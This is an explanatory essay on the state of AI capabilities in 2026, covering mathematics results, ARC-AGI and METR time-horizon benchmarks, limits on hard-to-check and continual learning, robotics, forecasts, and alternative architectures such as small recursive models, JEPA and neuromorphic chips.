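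One famous proof could be luck, so it helps to count how many problems have been solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which is evidence against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

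*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's large release of 6 October. The company gave a model about 4,000 problems that nobody had solved before and published 372 results, or about one for every 11 problems. Of these results, 63% solved the problem completely and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, close to djbinder's share. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

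AI's mathematical ability may still be uneven in other ways. For example, the 2026 results are weak evidence about whether AI can choose a good problem. The mathematician Daniel Litt discussed this unevenness in Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, when a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a fair baseline for what AI could do.

Physics calculations are closer to ordinary technical work, since they often involve finding the right paper, adapting its method and writing a program. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. In one, the solver has to simulate a fluid flowing over a flat plate and measure the spacing of the patterns that first form. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring specialty much longer.

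OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web and run programs, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Without the web it got 46. The team at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, got 27.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because they extend known results with known techniques. Calculation comes late in physics, after someone has built a theory, picked a question worth asking and turned it into something calculable. In the team's experience, agents are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked for new problems, they also dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The team hasn't measured either weakness and says other researchers may have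 had different experiences.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Each of François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles has its own rule, so a model can't solve one by recalling a rule it has seen before. People find the puzzles easy. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private set. GPT-4o, which could pass many professional exams, scored about 5% in 2024. Sceptics considered this contrast some of the best evidence that language models mostly recombined what they had memorised.

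Reasoning models began to solve the original puzzles at the end of 2024, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, of the two to ten who tried it. That is a much weaker standard than a typical person solving all of them. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and later that year ARC Prize (2025) still thought AGI needed new ideas. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

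ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch. ARC Prize analysed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 that spring and found three systematic errors of reasoning, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports. The scores then rose within months:

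| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Under 1% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 81.2% | |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long, but gives no hints about the games.

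Constantin (2026) attributed Astra's score to the software around the model, or "harness", in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Memory certainly matters a great deal. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same kind of change had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the change. The models have clearly improved too, since the best score on ARC Prize's own setup rose from under 1% to 81.2% in about eight months.

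The adapted score is the better guide to what a working system can do, because anyone who builds a product will let the model keep its reasoning. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also indicates how well a model decides what to write down. The gap of 30 to 50 points between the two scores shows that models are still weak at deciding this, although software can largely make up for it in a short game.

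According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. It had in effect built a small symbolic world model, which LeCun and Marcus say a language model needs and can't get from more of the same training. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The games are tiny and change only when the player acts, so this doesn't prove that it could do the same in a real-world setting such as a kitchen. But ARC-AGI is no longer evidence that deep learning can't handle unfamiliar problems.

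### Time horizons

A puzzle score doesn't indicate how much work a model can do by itself. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure that. METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

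For example, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% success rate on 25-minute tasks, according to figures in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. That fits a *b* of about 0.8, so we'd expect it to succeed on 23% of ten-hour tasks.

By January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure. The tests contained few tasks that long, and METR had often only estimated how long people would need for them. By mid-2026 the horizon was 12 to 24 hours. If it has kept doubling every four months, it is now 24 to 48 hours, or three to six working days.

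METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability was enough to raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. This makes recent progress more impressive, because models passed 30 minutes around the start of 2025 and the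 horizon has doubled faster since then.

### Pretraining loss

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The calculation uses data that OpenAI published in November 2026, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on how well its models, before any post-training, predict company code they haven't seen. When Ilya Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, many people took this to mean that its gains were already slowing.

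Scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last. Suppose the earlier decline came from effective compute growing tenfold a year. To make the loss fall seven times as fast in the same way, effective compute would have to grow about ten-million-fold a year. Nobody can buy chips nearly that fast, so most of the change must come from better methods or better data.

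OpenAI's record covers only code. Models trained on more or cleaner code will improve at code faster than at other things. The record is therefore strong evidence that pretraining hasn't stalled, but much weaker evidence that general ability is rising at the same pace.

### Work that is hard to check

Current models are most clearly weak at work where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a mediocre one. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks taken from its own research and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

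Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault could be the most serious, because a model that can't recognise better work can't easily learn from it and is a poor judge when companies use it to grade other models.

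In its November update, METR reported that it had asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

Both organisations are small and tested models on their own specialised work, so neither result shows how AI would do in an average office. But the physicists' impressions are consistent with both results, and all three groups used the best models of autumn 2026. These models can solve a well-posed problem that has gone unsolved for decades, yet they are unreliable at judging which problems and findings matter.

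The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning depends on quick, reliable checks. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts often disagree even then. Companies can pay experts to grade such work, but that produces thousands of examples, while an automatic checker could produce millions.

### Learning from experience, and from little of it

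An agent with frozen weights has to rely on notes, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how well this can work. Alexis Fox and colleagues won a prize for letting a model write code to search a complete history of what it had seen and done in a game.

A job lasts much longer than a game, and a worker who takes in 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year takes in 18 million words, many times what most models can hold in context at once. An agent could store all of that and search it, but it's less clear that searching can replace the skill people build through practice, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse.

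Some systems do change their weights while in use. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, independent researcher Mithil Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand ARC-AGI puzzles, including the ones it would be tested on, with their solutions hidden. The run took an hour and a half on one gaming GPU and cost 67 cents, and the model scored 44% on the original ARC-AGI. But the training lasts for only one test, and the hard part of continual learning is to keep learning for months without catastrophic forgetting.

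Vakde is mainly interested in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs. His model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, has since reached 35.69% on that test's public leaderboard. The winning entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. So researchers are making progress on sample efficiency within deep learning, at least on puzzles.

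Language models still need far more data than people. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, a difference of more than 100,000-fold. Yet once trained, models can use their general knowledge to learn something new very efficiently. GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people. If AGI only has to learn efficiently after training, the training itself is just an expense that companies pay once and spread over millions of users. But the need for so much data could still be a serious obstacle in fields where little exists, such as research on a rare disease or a new kind of machine.

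### Robots and driverless cars

Robots have little data to learn from, and collecting more takes time. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots had to do 50 household chores in simulated homes, with about 200 human demonstrations of each chore to learn from. The winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Mistakes also matter more in a real home, where a robot can break dishes. That result is a year old and robots have improved since, so the best score today is probably higher. Still, no robot is close to being as useful for housework as coding agents are for software.

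Driverless cars have gone further because companies have spent well over a decade and a lot of money on one task. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to an analysis Fortune reported in November 2026. The figure is the company's own, but the sample is very large.

Those miles amount to 20,000 years of driving at the average American's 13,500 miles a year. Despite this experience, some of the cars drove into a construction closure, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. People make such mistakes too, but most learner drivers understand a police roadblock without having practised on one. The cars are now safer than people on ordinary roads, where they have had plenty of practice, but they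 still handle unusual situations less sensibly.

### Six predictions

Several people on each side have made predictions precise enough to check. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could correctly answer what happens to the object. LeCun's prediction was therefore wrong as he stated it, though he can reply that answering a question about tables isn't the same as understanding them.

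In May 2022 Gary Marcus predicted that AI would not pass even three of his five tests by 2029. Two of the tests involve understanding a novel and a film, and models can now answer most questions about either. Models are also good at the third, which is turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The fourth requires 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language, and "bug-free" is a high standard even for people. The fifth is cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. A strict judge might still rule for Marcus today because he asked for reliability, but his position looks weak with two years left.

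Another sceptic's forecast was more accurate. In August 2025, a LessWrong commenter in the thread started by tdo wrote that no model was likely to reach eight times GPT-5's time horizon that year, the level implied by a curve in the *AI 2027* scenario. At the end of the year, the best model's horizon was a little over twice GPT-5's.

*AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in software projects. Another commenter noted that its forecast required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for even faster progress that year, such as an eight-hour horizon by August, but said in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this faster progress hadn't happened.

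Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in the other direction, guessing too low. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave 15 to 40 hours as the likely range. Seven weeks later she thought this was much too conservative. Her guess was low compared with the extrapolated figure of 24 to 48 hours, but not by much.

The optimists' worst prediction was about the physical world. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020, and Waymo, the industry leader, still has only thousands.

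Six hand-picked predictions can't show which side forecasts better. In the two big failures, LeCun underestimated what a model could learn from text, and Musk underestimated how long it takes to make a self-driving car reliable. People who extrapolated software trends over about a year were usually off by no more than a factor of a few.

### Missing engineering or a missing principle

The ARC-AGI record shows the risk of deciding too quickly whether a remaining gap needs a new idea or only more engineering. Many saw a score of 3% on puzzles that ordinary people could solve as a sign that the whole approach was wrong. Eighteen months later, models built on the same basic stack had nearly solved the test.

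A low score is therefore poor evidence of a missing principle. Better evidence would be models continuing to fail at a task despite plenty of data, quick feedback and years of effort from good researchers. Self-driving cars have had all three and have kept improving, so their remaining problems look like engineering problems. Memory in short tasks also looks like an engineering problem, since changing the surrounding software fixed most of it.

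Household robots and research judgment haven't been tested fairly by this standard, because both lack data and quick feedback. To test judgment, a company could train a model on several thousand expert verdicts about which biology projects were worth doing, then try it on biology projects it hasn't seen and on economics projects. If it improved at both, the gap would be mostly a shortage of data that is fairly cheap to fix. If it improved only at biology, developers would have to collect verdicts field by field, which is the slow route that Erdil expects. If it improved at neither, that would suggest something more basic is missing.

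Continual learning is the best candidate for a missing principle. Researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s, a lack of data isn't what holds them back, and companies would make a lot of money from an agent that got better at its job every week. The obvious test is to give an agent the same job for six months without retraining it, and compare its mistakes in the last month with those in the first. If notes and search let the agent reduce its mistakes as fast as a new employee does, frozen weights don't matter much for AGI.

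Researchers have struggled to improve sample efficiency for about as long, and models still need enormously more data than children do. But even if models lack a principle that lets children learn from less data, AGI may not require it, just as aeroplanes can cross oceans despite using far more energy than birds of the same weight would.

It's harder to say whether current systems can invent new ideas, because it's difficult to define what would count. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch a test of this ability, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with something new, not just apply what it knows. If systems score near zero at first, results from earlier versions suggest waiting at least a year before drawing strong conclusions from the scores.

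## How the alternatives have performed in tests

Researchers have now tested several alternatives on the same tests as mainstream deep learning, and a few have done surprisingly well for very little money. The significance of such a result depends on which system it is compared with, which costs the quoted price leaves out, and whether the designers could have studied the test questions beforehand.

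### A puzzle solver without a neural network

The cheapest result comes from AlexNot, a program with no neural network. Case and Danger (2026) report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035.

AlexNot looks for a program that compresses the examples, meaning that the program plus a list of its mistakes takes up less space than the examples themselves. For example, writing out a grid of 100 cells in ten colours cell by cell takes about 332 bits. If a 60-bit program gets 97 cells right, each of the three corrections needs a position and a colour, which take about 10 bits, so the total is about 90 bits. An 80-bit program that gets every cell right is better because it needs no corrections and the total stays at 80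 bits.

This scoring gives partly correct programs some credit, which helps AlexNot's evolutionary search because a program that gets three cells wrong can be a step towards one that gets them all right. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on concepts such as movement and counting, guide the search towards promising candidates. The search produces a weighted set of possible answers instead of a single best one.

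The winner of the 2025 ARC contest, a neural system called NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, and the third-placed entry scored 12.64%. Case and Danger therefore put AlexNot level with the top three at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. But their price works out to 0.4 cents per hour of processor time. At the more usual cloud price of about 4 cents, AlexNot would still be roughly 600 times cheaper than NVARC.

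The scores are harder to compare because the contest used hidden puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones, and people who write operations by hand may write ones that suit puzzles they have seen. The combined result is better evidence. AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden contest puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves time to run NVARC as well. Together they scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the site that hosts the contest. That leaderboard uses a different hidden set from the final ranking, so the gain over NVARC alone isn't exactly 7.5 points. If the two systems succeeded independently at rates of 24% and 13%, at least one of them would solve 34% of the puzzles. The combined score is close to that, so they probably do solve largely different puzzles.

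Case and Danger also used the method to rediscover differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements, so it isn't limited to coloured grids. They present it as a proof of concept and favour combining symbolic and neural methods. A leading language model now solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. It's unclear how much better AlexNot would do with more computation.

### Small recursive models

In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM). The model has only 27 million parameters and refines its answer by passing it repeatedly through two small networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. Sapient said the brain inspired this design and reported a score of 41% on the original ARC-AGI. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, checked the model, the model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, at $1.48 each, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2,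 according to the foundation's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

ARC Prize then tested which parts of the model mattered. Replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five points. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in to be improved. A single round of refinement added 13 points. The loop helped mainly during training, since a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both were limited to one pass in the test.

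HRM is also trained on the examples (though not the final answers) from the puzzles it will be tested on, whereas a person would work out an unfamiliar puzzle from its examples. Each training example is labelled with its puzzle's identifier, and in the test HRM receives only that identifier and a new grid. A version trained on those puzzles alone still scored 31%, so the other 560 puzzles in Sapient's training set added only ten percentage points.

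Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes a tiny recursive model (TRM) with a single network of 7 million parameters. It keeps the question *x*, its current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, and it repeats two steps:

z ← network(x, y, z), six times

y ← network(y, z), once

The model runs this cycle three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

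The Sudoku results show more clearly where the improvement came from. After training on 1,000 hard puzzles, HRM solved 55.0% of 423,000 test puzzles, and TRM solved 87.4%. HRM had saved memory by calculating the gradient through only the last steps of its cycle. Restoring that shortcut in TRM lowered its score to 56.5%, while going back to two separate networks lowered it only to 82.4%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from doing gradient descent more thoroughly, which counts against the idea that a brain-like hierarchy was the key to good performance.

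*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined one trained copy of TRM. It scored 40% when it attempted 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and took a vote on the answer, but 29.25% with a single try. Almost all of its final score came from the first of its four recursion steps. It solved nothing when the puzzle identifier was blank or wrong. These models are impressive for their size, but they have to train on a puzzle before they can solve it, which is why they cost more than a dollar a puzzle.

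Sapient has since applied the idea to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers say it competes with open models two to seven times its size that used at least 96 times as much computation.

Unusually, they also trained ordinary transformers with the same amount of computation, and raised the MMLU score in stages:

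| Model with a billion parameters | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained to predict questions and answers | 40.6% |
| Transformer trained to predict answers only | 47.7% |
| The same, reading the whole question at once | 53.2% |
| HRM with both changes | 60.7% |

About 12.6 of the 20 points came from changes that any transformer can adopt. A transformer with three billion parameters and the same training budget reached 56.7%. HRM's remaining four-point advantage is real, but it is far from a hundredfold saving. The comparison with other companies' models also favors HRM-Text, because it trained only on instructions and responses, which resemble the tests much more than ordinary web text does.

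### Replacing the transformer

State-space models, such as Mamba, have had the most serious tests. They process long texts with less computation than transformers because they compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, but this can lose details.

Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia tested the trade-off in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), training models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy from their input, such as finding one person's number in a long phone book. A hybrid with attention in only about 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted that it would generate text up to eight times faster. This is one of the best results for any alternative, because the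 models were large and trained the same way. But the hybrid is a modest change, since it is still trained by gradient descent on the same text and chips, and the leading companies can easily adopt it.

Pathway, an AI company, has moved further from the standard design. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model that reads a puzzle's examples one by one into a changing memory, then calculates its answer in repeated steps without writing out its reasoning. Its weights stay fixed while it does this, and its training includes no examples from the test puzzles, so unlike HRM it has to learn each rule from the examples as it reads them. It scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle.

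Pathway compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a low effort setting, which scored 34.2% at $0.04 a puzzle. At that price, Pathway's model was 57 times cheaper. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the gap to 11 times without any change in either model. The comparison also uses Pathway's cost of renting a chip but OpenAI's selling price, which may include a profit. Pathway's model is also a specialist trained on grid puzzles, while Luna is a general-purpose model.

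Engdahl and colleagues report that their model could sort up to five coloured bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only one answer right out of 24. On a similar set of 24, it got none right until they added an example with eight bars, and then it got 13. Part of its difficulty was therefore in extending a rule to more bars than it had been shown. Outside auditors reproduced the ARC score, although Pathway keeps the update rules and the training recipe secret. The company says early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like those of transformers. If so, the design would keep up with transformers as it grows, but not necessarily overtake them.

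For comparison, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a combination of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that reached 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 early in the year:

| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Three companies' models combined | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard | 72.9% | $38.90 |
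| BDH-CQ | ARC-AGI-1, public | 29.5% | $0.0007 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI-1, hidden | 32% | $1.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | ARC-AGI-1, leaderboard | 34.2% | $0.04, later about $0.008 |

The combined models solved five and a half times as many puzzles as AlexNot, but cost over a million times as much per puzzle. Cost per puzzle is only a good basis for comparing systems with similar scores. Buying more copies of AlexNot would not raise its score to the combined models' 72.9%, because every copy would fail on the same puzzles.

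### JEPA on video and robots

Researchers have tried LeCun's JEPA, which predicts encodings instead of pixels, at a larger scale than most of its rivals. Meta's V-JEPA 2 has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of internet video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that after training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could control a robot arm it had no data from. Meta reported in 2025 that when V-JEPA 2 predicted what someone in a kitchen would do next, its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, more often than those of earlier systems built for the task.

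The best way to test predicting encodings is to change only the encoder. In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built robot controllers on several kinds of visual encoder, with equal training budgets. V-JEPA's encodings worked better than those from networks trained to rebuild images, to tell images apart or to understand video, and their advantage was larger in unfamiliar conditions. However, the equal budgets covered only the last stage of training, not the training of the encoders themselves.

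They also trained part of their system on robot videos that came with instructions but no record of the robot's movements. On two real-world tasks that needed both arms, the success rate rose from 45% to 80%. In simulation, the extra videos helped far more than longer training on the original demonstrations. This supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn a lot about how to act by watching.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, then asked whether larger JEPA models are predictably better. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and fitted a formula for the prediction error:

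L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A, α and γ are constants. Unlike in an ordinary scaling law, the exponent changes as C grows. A fit to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models on real-robot recordings to within about 0.0006, while an ordinary law was off by three times as much.

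The simulated robots learned the easier task first. They could reach a given position after about 10^20 operations of training, but could push an object towards a target only after about 10^22. Even the second figure is about one two-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. But according to the formula, the models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with this data and training, so a much larger model may not help without more or better recordings.

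On a real arm, Zholus and colleagues ran the largest model beside two vision-language-action models, π0-FAST and π0.5, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements:

| Success rate | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

They warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. RoboJEPA receives a photograph of the finished task, which someone has to set up and take. The other two receive a sentence, and they may do badly at lifting because the word "lift" hardly appears in their robot training data. RoboJEPA also needs several seconds and multiple GPUs to plan. Faster planning is possible, at least for small models. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) cut planning time for the small LeWorldModel from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds by predicting the result of a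 whole series of actions directly. The robots still succeed only about half the time at tasks a toddler can do, so the tests show that JEPA can compete in robotics, but not that it offers a shorter route to AGI.

### Systems modelled on the brain

AXIOM, from the company VERSES, learns to play games without a neural network or gradient descent. It describes the screen as a small set of objects, keeps statistics on how they move and collide, and adds a new category when something doesn't fit the existing ones. It chooses actions partly for the expected reward and partly for what it might learn from them.

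In *AXIOM* (2025), Conor Heins and colleagues gave their system of the same name 10,000 steps of practice at each of ten simple games. On average it scored higher than DreamerV3, a DeepMind system that learns a neural world model, and it used fewer than 2 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. But the researchers had designed the games themselves, using plain coloured shapes, and AXIOM starts by assuming that the world consists of objects. A short trial favours a system with the right assumptions built in. A system that has to learn them might overtake AXIOM after a million steps, or in a game full of smoke and water, which are hard to divide into objects.

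The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, builds on a theory of the cortex. Its system, Monty, moves a small sensor over an object and stores what it finds at each position. Many copies of the same learning module can do this at once and vote on what the object is. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty learned 77 simulated household objects from few views, with thousands of times less computation than a vision transformer, and could add new objects without forgetting old ones, as continual learning requires. But recognising a single object in an empty space is a very small part of intelligence, and it's an open question whether the method would work for language or planning.

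### Neuromorphic and analog chips

A neuromorphic chip consists of artificial neurons that fire only occasionally. Each neuron adds up incoming pulses while its charge leaks away, and it fires when the charge reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, half of the charge leaks away at each step and each step brings in 0.6. The charge goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, and the neuron fires on the third step. A neuron that doesn't fire sends nothing for others to process, so the chip can skip most of the work if only one in 20 fires at a time, but it loses this advantage when most neurons are active.

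Intel's Hala Point computer, from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts, but language tests have used small models. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters for Intel's Loihi 2 chip. In early results, it ran up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small GPU and used half as much energy. That is useful for a hearing aid or a drone, but the test was on a much smaller scale than the work done in a data centre.

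Analog chips save energy by multiplying inside the memory that holds a neural network's weights. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy fetching those weights from a separate memory. In an analog chip, each weight is the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current passes through it. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts across conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens produce currents of 0.6 and 0.5 microamps. These add up to 1.1 microamps where the two wires join, which is the weighted sum the network needs.

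In 2023 researchers at IBM ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five such chips. It was nearly as accurate as in ordinary software, with an estimated 14 times the energy efficiency. The currents are slightly noisy and the devices drift over time, but another IBM team showed in simulation in 2025 that retraining could make a language model with 3.8 billion parameters tolerate the noise. Attention is also a problem because it multiplies numbers that the model has just computed, and storing these in analog memory is too slow to be worthwhile. If a chip cuts the energy for 80% of the work to a fourteenth and leaves the rest unchanged, total energy use falls only to about a quarter of what it was.

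All of these demonstrations ran models already trained on conventional hardware. Training is harder for analog chips because it changes the weights constantly and in very small steps.

Saving energy would also lower the cost of AI only slightly. A leading GPU uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, while renting the GPU costs about $2 an hour. To lower the cost much, the new chips would also have to be cheap to buy. Their energy savings would help more if progress is limited by how quickly companies can get power, or if AGI has to run in a robot.

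### The hardware lottery

Defenders of these systems can reasonably say that deep learning owes some of its lead to the hardware and software that happened to be available. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at running large networks. Progress became fast only two decades later, after people began using GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In the meantime, many experts thought neural networks were a dead end.

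The transformer also benefits from suiting the available hardware. It spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, which is what GPUs do best, and chip makers design each new generation with transformers in mind. Methods that rely on irregular pulses, or on a search that branches differently for each puzzle, leave much of a GPU idle. Mamba-2 adapts the Mamba model to GPUs. It restricts the original mathematics slightly so that most of the work becomes large multiplications, which makes its central calculation two to eight times faster on the same chips.

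Hooker's argument is a good reason not to dismiss a method just because it runs slowly today. But we can't use it to identify which neglected methods are promising, since a bad idea will also run slowly on the wrong chip. AlexNot runs on ordinary processors, which the industry has improved for half a century, so a lack of suitable hardware probably isn't what holds symbolic search back on harder puzzles.

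### When a small test points the wrong way

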